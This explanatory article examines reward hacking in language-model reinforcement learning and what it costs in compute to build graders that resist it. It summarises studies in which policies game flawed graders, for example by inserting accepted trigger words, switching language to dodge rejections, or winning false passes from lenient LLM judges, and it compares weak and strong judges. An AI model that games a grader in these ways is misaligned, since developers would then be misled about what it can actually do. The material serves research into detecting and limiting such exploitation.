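# The compute cost of exploit-resistant grading in reinforcement learning

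## What a grader does in reinforcement learning and how a model exploits it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grading procedure gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to improve a model's mathematics, programming or use of software tools. The model being trained is the *policy*, each answer or sequence of actions it produces during training is a *rollout*, and the score is the *reward*. A *grader* is anything that turns a rollout into a reward, whether a short program or another language model.

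The grader scores rollouts in place of careful human judges, because having people judge every rollout would be too expensive. It makes mistakes, and the training algorithm treats a mistaken reward the same as an earned one. A policy can therefore raise its score without the improvement that the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking or *exploitation*. Developers can make a grader harder to exploit by using a larger model, letting it reason for longer or running it more than once, but all of this takes compute that could have gone into more training. Whoever sets the budget needs to know how much resistance to exploitation a given amount of extra grading compute adds.

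### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows where the grader comes in. A step begins with a batch of prompts, such as maths problems. The policy answers every prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, so that each prompt has a group of different rollouts. The grader gives every rollout a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the same group and computes the rollout's *advantage*:

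advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the training algorithm updates the policy's weights. The update makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The next training step starts from the updated policy.

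Proximal policy optimization, an older method, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's mean reward as the estimate. This saves memory but gives the grader more to do. Because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison with other rollouts, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The run in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 for each question. Smaller experiments use fewer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained on 16 programming problems per step with 16 rollouts each, and in a second environment on 32 arithmetic puzzles with 8 each. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used 64 sums with 4 rollouts each. Each of these three smaller setups produces 256 rollouts per step, so a grader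 that checks each rollout once makes 256 checks per step, or 128,000 over the 500 steps that Egashira and colleagues allowed.

### How one false pass steers an update

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one problem and all four are wrong. The grader runs only a few tests, and one of the wrong programs passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.5 (using the sample formula, which divides by three here). The false pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = +1.5, and the other three get −0.5 each. An accurate grader would have given all four programs 0, and equal rewards produce no update, so the whole update for this prompt comes from the grader's mistake.

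A false pass gets a smaller advantage when other programs in its group also pass. If one of the other programs had been correct, the two passes would have had an advantage of 0.87 each. The false pass would still have been rewarded, and it would have cut the correct program's advantage by nearly half. With three passes the advantage is 0.5, and with four it is zero. For a group of K rollouts of which k pass, Li and colleagues give the advantage of a pass as the square root of (K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (Kk). In a group of 16, a lone false pass gets 3.75, against 0.97 when half the group passes. Grading mistakes therefore have the most effect on problems that the policy can hardly solve, because there is rarely a correct pass in the group to reduce the false pass's advantage.

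Many grades have no effect on training because every answer in the group gets the same reward. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) collected 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and graded them with four rule-based programs. All eight rewards were the same in about 65% of the groups. The grader still had to process those groups, because nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

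A policy can learn to exploit a grader without access to the grader's code or any concept of a grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and notes that repeated reward feedback is enough for training to find such answers. When a wrong answer passes by chance, similar answers become slightly more common in the next step. Some of those also pass, and training reinforces them in the same way.

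### What each kind of grader computes

The simplest grader is a program. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, and for code, it runs tests. No neural network has to process the rollout, so grading uses only ordinary processor time. A string comparison takes little, but a full test suite can take a lot. Gupta and Joshi (2026) synthesized 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, whereas incomplete test suites accept wrong code.

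A *reward model* is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer that a person or a stronger model preferred. It processes the prompt and the rollout in one forward pass (one run of the input through the network) and generates no text, so the compute it uses depends on its size and the length of its input.

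An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads grading instructions, the prompt, sometimes a reference answer, and the rollout, and then writes a verdict. A *reasoning judge* writes out its thinking first. This affects the compute budget because a language model processes everything it reads in parallel but writes one token at a time, with a further forward pass for each. A one-word verdict takes little longer than the reading alone, but writing a long chain of reasoning first can take up most of the judge's time. Judges also tend to be too lenient, though there are exceptions. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a standard set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

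A judge can also grade with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, which may come from an LLM judge, a program or a reward model. If a judge scores one criterion at a time, a rubric with ten criteria requires 2,560 verdicts per step for 256 rollouts, and the judge reads every rollout ten times. Putting all ten criteria into one request avoids the repeated reading, but the judge still has to write ten verdicts per rollout.

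### The rise and fall of the reference score

Researchers had often seen policies get worse while their rewards went up, but they had seldom measured this carefully, because tracking true quality through a training run takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a small model and used the gold model to score the policy's answers during training.

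The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and fell. To place the peak they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for this distance, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

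gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. In their runs α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so a larger grader moved the peak further out and made it higher. This was already a measurement of resistance against grading cost, since the number of parameters largely sets the price of a forward pass.

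Two remedies that need less compute worked less well. Penalizing distance from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. More preference data helped, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the distance budget (the divergence itself) or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, when the number of comparisons is the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about a quarter. They optimized by selecting among or reweighting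 a fixed model's answers, so the law still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

The gold model has flaws of its own, so the 2022 experiment could not detect exploitation that fooled both models. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a grader, and they advised against extrapolating to stronger policies. Curves of the same shape have since appeared with LLM judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions under a weak judge peaked at step 200 on a separate medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under a stronger judge, the policy was still improving when training ended.

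Some researchers reserve "reward hacking" for the falling part of the curve. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, defines it as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. The wider sense is more useful for planning a compute budget, because compute is also wasted when the reward keeps rising but the policy's real ability stays the same.

### Random error and systematic error

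Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's own training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model keeps giving them higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the grader does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that when the training score is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting high scores partly selects answers with favorable noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the training score, but it keeps rising if the noise is well-behaved.

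Egashira and colleagues distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once we know whether the answer is right, nothing else about the question or the answer changes the chance of a wrong verdict. It is systematic if that chance also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, for example by producing the keyword.

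Random grading errors are comparatively mild in GRPO because it subtracts each group's mean reward. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and a random 20% of wrong ones, the subtraction removes the 20% that both kinds of answer share. Right answers still score 0.7 higher on average than wrong ones, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. The policy update is therefore weaker but still in the correct direction, though dividing by the standard deviation changes the exact factor. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed at 30%, and slower learning can lower the final score in runs of fixed length.

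Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums with long decimals, where a program can check every answer exactly. They introduced various errors into that program and used it to train models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random error delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. The same was true of systematic false rejections. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one of the models learned to reply in Chinese. Systematic false passes did more harm. A grader that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was passing almost everything by about step 50, and learning stalled. Learning also plateaued with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the policy learned to write code it could not run and then state an arbitrary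 number.

Whether training plateaued or collapsed depended on the behaviour that accompanied the trigger. Answers that open with "Certainly", for example, can still contain good arithmetic. When answers with the trigger were worse than average, training collapsed if the trigger was common at the start, but the trigger tended to die out if it was rare. The grader's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes well. When the researchers narrowed the range of near-misses the grader accepted to the half on one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but the outcome was worse.

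Models also exploit graders that nobody has corrupted on purpose. *Gaia2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which an agent learned to get false passes from an LLM judge until the researchers added another check. But a policy does not always learn to exploit a grader that gives false passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on an ordinary, incomplete set of programming tests with training on a hardened one. Under the incomplete tests, 8.82% of the rewarded rollouts were false passes, and close to half of those false passes were truly wrong programs. However, the policy was being rewarded for mistakes it already made and was not learning new ones.

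In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a hypothesis for why such results differ. A wrong answer gets a positive advantage on prompts where the grader accepts it and a negative one where the grader rejects it, and all these updates change the same weights. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, and varied only how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were false passes. When each problem had its own accepted mistake, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, the average ended at 16%, but runs varied so much that this is consistent with no change. At three times the learning rate, false passes grew sharply in all ten runs. The experiment is a toy, and applying its result to large models is still conjecture. It does bear on which errors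 a better grader has to fix, because two repairs that removed the same number of grading errors left the network up to 38 percentage points apart in true accuracy, depending on whether they removed the mistakes that the model repeats across prompts.

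## Measuring the share of a training budget that grading takes

The *grading share* is grading compute divided by the total compute of the training run. A developer needs to know this share before adopting a better grader, because tripling the grading compute adds 4% to the run's total compute if the share is 2%, but doubles the total if the share is 50%.

### The arithmetic of the grading share

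Let c be the cost of generating one rollout and training on it, g the cost of one verdict on that rollout, and m the number of verdicts per rollout. Then

grading share = mg ÷ (c + mg)

The compute used for grading and for training has to be measured in the same unit. The most practical is the GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for one hour), because developers rent or reserve their hardware that way.

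A developer who knows the share with one verdict, s, can work out the share for any other number without knowing c or g. Set the cost of a rollout with one verdict to 1. Grading then costs s and everything else costs 1 − s. With m verdicts, grading costs ms and the total rises to 1 + (m − 1)s, so the share becomes

ms ÷ (1 + (m − 1)s)

The table works this out for starting shares of 18% and 50%, which are both close to figures from real runs described below.

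| Share with one verdict | Verdicts per rollout | Grading share | Cost of the run | Rollouts on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 | 18% | 1.00× | 100% |
| 18% | 3 | 40% | 1.36× | 74% |
| 18% | 8 | 64% | 2.26× | 44% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 1.00× | 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 2.00× | 50% |
| 50% | 8 | 89% | 4.50× | 22% |

As the number of verdicts grows, grading's share of compute levels off near 100%, while total compute keeps rising linearly. If grading takes 50% of the compute with one verdict, going from three verdicts to eight raises its share only from 75% to 89% but makes the run use 2.25 times as much compute. Total compute is therefore the more useful measure once grading dominates a run.

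A developer can also set a ceiling on grading's share and work out how many verdicts fit under it. Grading stays at or below half of the run's compute if m is no more than (1 − s) ÷ s, which allows 19 verdicts at a starting share of 5%, four at 18% and one at 50%. The starting share also limits savings. If grading takes 5% of a run's compute, switching to a grader that used no compute would save only that 5%.

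The number of verdicts per rollout can be a fraction. Some judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Eight rollouts per prompt form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 3.5 verdicts per rollout, each on a longer input. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used judges that score answers one at a time, because comparisons take much more compute under GRPO.

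The formula also assumes that every verdict on a rollout takes the same amount of compute. Repeated verdicts can take less, because the judge's software can keep its processed version of the prompt and rollout in memory and reuse it. If reading the prompt and rollout takes a units of compute and writing a verdict takes b, then m verdicts take a + mb instead of m(a + b). This saves a large share of the compute when the judge replies in one word, and very little when it reasons at length.

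### Shares in measured runs

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges that reason before they score. They reserved 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judges, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Grading therefore took up about 3,840 GPU-hours, or 50% of the total. This share measures reserved hardware, not how heavily the judges' GPUs were used. They write that reasoning judges can take "at least as much compute as the policies", since a judge has to grade every rollout. This is plausible given the output limits, which let the judge write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048.

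Comparing runs with and without a judge is more informative. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds. A string comparison graded the final answer, and an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each search round to give the useful ones more of the credit. Ordinary GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. With the judge on a fifth GPU, training took 11.7 hours.

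Wang and colleagues describe this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. Of the additional 23.3 GPU-hours, the fifth GPU accounts for 11.7, and the other 11.6 come from the four policy GPUs running 2.9 hours longer. The method uses the judge's scores only in rollouts with a correct final answer, so it needs scores for only about 15,800 search rounds across 25,600 rollouts, or 0.6 per rollout. Some of the extra time may be unrelated to grading, since the two training methods can produce policies that search for different lengths of time.

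*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered questions from retrieved documents, and a judge checked whether its reasoning followed from them. The runs used the same hardware, data and number of steps, and differed only in whether the judge's reward was switched on. Over 312 steps, the judge raised the running time from 9.58 to 11.74 hours. That is an overhead of 22.6% relative to the run without a judge, and a share of 18% of the run with one. Running time again leaves out the extra hardware. The policy used four H100 GPUs, and the judge used the other four on the same machine. A run without a judge would need only the policy's four GPUs, so the fair comparison is 38 GPU-hours against 94, and the judge accounts for 59% of the larger figure.

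A third way is to time the judge on its own. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) did this while training policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on medical questions. The rubrics averaged 11.6 criteria in the cost measurements, and the judge ruled on up to three criteria per request, so each rollout took 4.3 requests on average. The open model Gemma 4 26B, run on the team's own hardware, graded one rollout in 0.51 seconds of H100 time. A run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, produces 96,000 rollouts, which take about 14 GPU-hours to grade.

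Grading's share of the budget depends on how many GPU-hours a training run takes, and Plesner and colleagues give conflicting figures for this. They list approximate needs of 12 GPU-hours for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, 18 for the 4-billion one and 24 for the 8-billion one, "per cell", which seems to mean per run. Grading would then take 54%, 44% and 37% of the budget, respectively. However, they also logged 1,415 hours on eight-GPU machines for all policy training, and their results cover 46 completed runs. That is about 246 GPU-hours per run, which would reduce grading's share to 5%. The real share on this second reading is probably between 5% and 10%, because the total includes unfinished runs and the policies used only four or six of the eight GPUs in a machine.

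| Experiment | Policy | Judge | GPUs for policy + judge | Grading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned Qwen3 reasoning judges, up to 8 billion | 32 + 32 A100 | 50% of reserved GPUs |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 or 8 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 4 + 1 | 25% by time, 20% of reserved GPUs, 40% by added GPU-hours |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 + 4 H100 | 18% by time, 50% of reserved GPUs, 59% by added GPU-hours |
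| Plesner and colleagues | 8 billion | Gemma 4 26B | 6 H100 for the policy, judge timed separately | 37%, or 5% to 10%, by judge time |

All of these policies are small. With the same judge, a larger policy lowers the grading share because c rises and g does not, as the first set of figures from Plesner and colleagues illustrates. It is uncertain how far this holds for much larger policies, because a judge that grades a small policy well may be too weak to grade a large one.

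### Why running time is a poor measure of compute

The run by Liu, Zhang and colleagues has a grading share of 18%, 50% or 59%, depending on the method of counting. To see why, suppose that P GPUs need t hours for the policy's work and J GPUs need u hours for grading, and that both groups are busy at the same time for o of those hours. Then

running time = t + u − o

time added by grading = u − o

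share of reserved GPUs = J ÷ (P + J)

share of compute used = Ju ÷ (Pt + Ju)

The time grading adds to a run depends on how much it overlaps with other work, although overlap does not change the amount of grading. The share of reserved GPUs depends on how much hardware is set aside for the judge. Only the share of compute used matches c and g, but it requires the judge's working time u, which cannot be calculated from the running time alone.

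Step times still put limits on the judge's share of the compute. In the experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a step took 110.5 seconds without the judge and 135.5 with it. The judge must have worked for at least roughly the 25 added seconds, so it used at least 18% of the compute, or 55% if it worked through the entire step. The response time of a single request is even less useful for estimating the share. Each request took 5 to 7 seconds, so grading the 512 rollouts in a step one after another would have taken about 50 minutes. But the judge processed many requests at once, and did much of the work while the policy's GPUs were busy anyway.

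*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader designed to make the most of such overlap. The policies it grades operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing, and their GPUs sit idle while the computer carries out each action. One component of the grader describes what changed between the screenshots before and after each action, and another identifies which element the policy clicked. Neither depends on later actions, so both can run as soon as the screenshots arrive. Only the last stage has to wait for the rollout to finish. In that stage, the grader reads the descriptions and looks up missing details in individual screenshots, for up to eight rounds.

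For a rollout of 50 actions, this design calls the grading model 100 times during the rollout and at most about 16 times afterwards. The policy waits only for the last few calls, so the added time can be short. The compute can still be large, because the grading model is called twice per action and has 9 billion parameters, slightly more than the policies it grades. These calls cost almost nothing extra if they run on GPUs that would otherwise be idle, but the developer pays for them in full if they run on separate GPUs.

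Running time can also overstate grading compute. If the 32 GPUs running a policy sit idle for an hour while a judge runs on one GPU, the total rises by 33 GPU-hours, but grading used only one. A faster judge server or better scheduling would remove most of that idle time without changing the grader.

Large judges often occupy far more GPU capacity than they use. The judge in the experiment by Wang and colleagues has 116.8 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. All the parameters have to fit in GPU memory, but the judge does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model. In a small training run, such a judge can take up a whole GPU and leave it idle most of the time. Extra verdicts then add almost no GPU time until the GPU is fully busy, after which each one adds its full amount. A developer who measures g at low load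 will therefore overestimate how much GPU time a second or third verdict adds.

How to divide the GPUs is a separate decision. Suppose that N GPUs can switch between the policy's work and grading without any loss, and that both jobs spread perfectly over them. If the developer splits them into two fixed groups that take turns instead, one group is always waiting. The best split then gives the judge and the policy GPUs in the ratio √s to √(1 − s), and the run takes

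1 + 2√(s(1 − s))

times as long as it would with switching. The factor is 1.77 at a grading share of 18% and 2 at a share of 50%. With complete overlap the penalty disappears, provided that the GPUs are split in proportion to the work. Switching has its own cost, since the server has to move the weights of one model out of memory and those of the other in. For a judge of over 100 billion parameters, dedicated GPUs with good overlap may be the simpler choice.

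When a judge runs on another company's servers, its compute does not appear in the developer's GPU-hours. Plesner and colleagues note that their 1,415 machine-hours cover only policy training, and that the judges ran through paid APIs or on separately hosted machines. Comparing published compute totals therefore requires checking whether each one includes grading.

### How the length of the answers changes the share

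A rough estimate is possible before any training run. As a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass that training also needs takes four. For a policy with N parameters and a rollout of T tokens, generation then takes about 2NT operations and training another 6NT. A judge with M active parameters that reads R tokens and writes W tokens needs about 2M(R + W). If we ignore the prompt, the ratio of the two costs is

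g ÷ c ≈ M(R + W) ÷ (4NT)

The policy's operations increase in proportion to the answer length T. As policies learn to reason at length, the grading share shrinks towards zero only if the judge does not have to read the extra text. With a judge that is as large as the policy and always writes 2,000 tokens, grading takes 56% of the operations for answers of 500 tokens, 33% for 2,000 tokens and 22% for 20,000 tokens. The share never falls below 20%, because the judge reads every token that the policy writes. If the judge instead reads only a final answer of 500 tokens and none of the 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the share drops to 3%. The share also shrinks in this way when a program compares only the final answer with a key.

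When a rubric is split over several requests, the judge reads the answer once per request, which averaged 4.3 times in the setup of Plesner and colleagues. Their prompts put the instructions and the conversation first and the criteria last, so that a server that supports caching can reuse its earlier processing. On their legal and financial questions, the average answer grew during training from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. They measured the 0.51 seconds per rollout on a fixed sample of medical answers, and they caution that the actual compute needed depends on how much the answers grow.

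A judge's size is a poor guide to how many tokens it will write. Plesner and colleagues gave 52 candidate judges the same grading task, all set to low reasoning effort. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B each read just over 200,000 tokens, but Gemma wrote 3,314 in total while the slightly smaller Qwen wrote 396,271. By the rule of thumb, Qwen needed 2.4 times as many operations, and the gap in GPU time would normally be wider.

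Counting operations underestimates the grading share for judges that write a lot, because it treats reading and writing alike, although writing one token at a time usually leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Liu, Yu and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and reserved half of their GPUs for judging. Counting operations gives a grading share of only 27% for that pairing when both models write up to their limits. Idle hardware and slow writing probably each account for some of the difference, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

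### What to include in the measurement

Training the judge also takes compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues first taught each reasoning judge to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. This took two or three passes over the data, each lasting about 10 hours on 8 A100s. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning for 100 to 200 steps, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 A100s. Together, the two stages took between 800 and 1,520 GPU-hours per judge, not counting the compute gpt-oss-120b used to label some 164,000 examples. If the judge is used for a single policy run, its training raises the grading share from 50% to between 55% and 58%. If three runs share the judge, the grading share is 52% to 53%.

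Evaluating a trained policy can add to the judge's workload. Liu, Zhang and colleagues graded about 160,000 rollouts in each training run, and they used the same judge to grade another 30,000 answers, 19% as many, when evaluating a trained policy. Evaluation should not count toward the training run's grading share, but the developer has to cover it from the same budget.

For a planned run, the developer can measure both c and g in a short trial. The developer trains for a few dozen steps with a programmed reward that takes little compute in place of the judge, then divides the GPU-hours by the number of rollouts to get c. The judge then grades the stored rollouts separately, with enough requests at once to keep its GPUs busy, and g is the GPU-hours per verdict. Comparing the grading share calculated from c and g with the judge's share of the GPUs reserved for the full run shows how much of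 the hardware is idle. The developer needs to repeat both measurements with rollouts from later in training because the share may change. Answers that double in length, as they did on the legal and financial questions, can change c and g by different amounts.

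## Choosing between a cheap judge and a strong one

Two 2026 experiments with rubrics seem to support opposite choices of judge, but both results can hold because the experiments varied different things and ran for different lengths of time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies increasingly exploited a weak judge as training went on, but not a stronger one. Plesner and colleagues found that judges costing about 1% as much as a frontier model can train a policy almost as well as the best judge they tried.

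### Four runs that differed only in the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares two training runs on medical questions and two on science questions. All four started from the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and used the same settings. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded the other. Every question had its own rubric, averaging about 26 criteria in a sample of 500. A medical run made five passes over 12,519 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of about a million rollouts and 26 million verdicts on individual criteria.

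The researchers first tested both judges on answers from the untrained policy. As a reference they used three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. During training, they measured exploitation every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge now passed but had not passed 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria

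| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the reference before training | False passes, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

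Some of this "exploitation" is ordinary judge error that was present before training. According to the reference judges' grades, the untrained policy met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. If that also holds for the answers used to test the judges, false passes made up 10.3 ÷ (29.2 − 6.8 + 10.3) = 31% of GPT-4o-mini's passes before training, where 10.3 and 6.8 are its percentages of false passes and false rejections. The same calculation gives 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. These are rough estimates, partly because they use a majority of the reference judges instead of all three. They suggest that the exploitation rate stayed close to the ordinary error rate under the stronger judge but rose to roughly twice that rate under the weaker one.

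A larger policy did not reduce exploitation. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the stronger judge. In 36% of the cases, the judge passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the exact claim.

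The gap between the judges looks smaller when they are measured against human experts. The researchers compared each model's grades with expert labels using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, level with the three frontier models at 79 to 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The policy increasingly exploited GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-OSS-120B, though their scores differed by only four to six points.

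### Judges at about 1% of the reference price

Plesner and colleagues trained policies with 12 of the 52 judges they screened. Three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies, grading one criterion per request and using more reasoning than the training judges. The table lists prices for grading medical answers, and the last column scales them to a run of 96,000 rollouts.

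| Judge | Use | Tokens per answer | Price per 1,000 answers | Price per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reference | 21,321 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reference | 17,093 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Training | 5,498 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Training | 5,514 | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Training | 6,157 | $0.08 | $8 |

Plesner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a low-cost judge. The first, always using Gemma 4 26B, cut the grading price by 98.8%. Policies trained with it ended, on average, 1.0 point out of 100 behind those trained with the best judge tested, and made 95% of the available improvement. The second, using the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference on at least 80% of criteria, usually selected GPT-OSS-20B. It cut the price by 99.7%, but the policies ended 2.7 points behind and made 82% of the improvement. On the mixed set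 of easy and hard medical questions, policies trained the second way ended 6.2 points behind and missed more than half of the improvement.

These averages cover only the policy with 8 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-20B did worse as the judge for smaller policies. On the mixed medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter policy fell from 38 points before training to 36 after it, and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell from 29 to 26. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, both ended slightly above their starting scores, at 39 and 32.

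Training with some judges lowered the policy's score. When Qwen3 8B graded an 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy's score on hard medical questions fell from 16 to 8, and the researchers could not explain why. LFM2 24B, the least accurate of the 12 judges, raised the same policy's score from 16 to 21 but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score from 8 to 3. The smaller policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Both failed runs cost little in grading fees, but each used the GPU time of a full training run.

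The reported losses of 1 to 3 points from using low-compute judges are probably underestimates. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it scored, so a developer with new data cannot count on picking an equally good judge in advance. They also did not run controlled repeats with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

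### How much of the saving is compute

Opus costs 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the table, mostly because its price per token is higher. It processes only 3.9 times as many tokens. When Plesner and colleagues ran Opus with the low-cost settings (three criteria per request and little reasoning), it used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma.

Their figures imply that Opus costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. With the low-cost settings, it would therefore cost about $41 per 1,000 answers. The factor of 296 then breaks down into three parts:

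296 ≈ 3.2 (grading settings) × 1.44 (token count) × 63 (average price per token)

A developer can get the factor of 3.2 without changing judges. The factor of 63 depends on what each company charges, which reflects profit margin and demand as well as model size, so it does not measure compute. A developer who runs judges on their own hardware should compare GPU-seconds per verdict, as in the previous section, because a 98.8% saving in dollars does not imply an equal saving in GPU time. Prices can also be unreliable. The GPT-OSS-20B price came from one provider that charged about a third of the list price, and the provider of Gemma 4 26B reported no price, so Plesner and colleagues used a list price.

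### Why both results can hold

A judge's price is a poor predictor of its accuracy. In the screening test by Plesner and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B agreed with Opus on 90.0% of criteria and cost 3 cents for the whole test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 82.7% and cost $1.06. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the other experiment, is also a low-cost judge by the standards of Plesner and colleagues, at 8 cents against $1.43 for Opus with the same settings. Both experiments therefore suggest that a developer can get resistance to exploitation without paying frontier prices.

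A developer cannot take an agreement rate such as "above 90%" from one paper as a safe threshold for another task. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference on 92% of medical criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but on only 84% in the screening test. The two experiments used different rubrics, answers and reference judges.

The loss of 1 to 3 points is also relative to the best judge that Plesner and colleagues trained with. They didn't train a policy with any of the three reference judges, because grading with them would have cost too much. Nobody knows whether Opus would have produced a better policy than Gemma 4 26B, so the experiment cannot show how much a developer loses by not paying for Opus.

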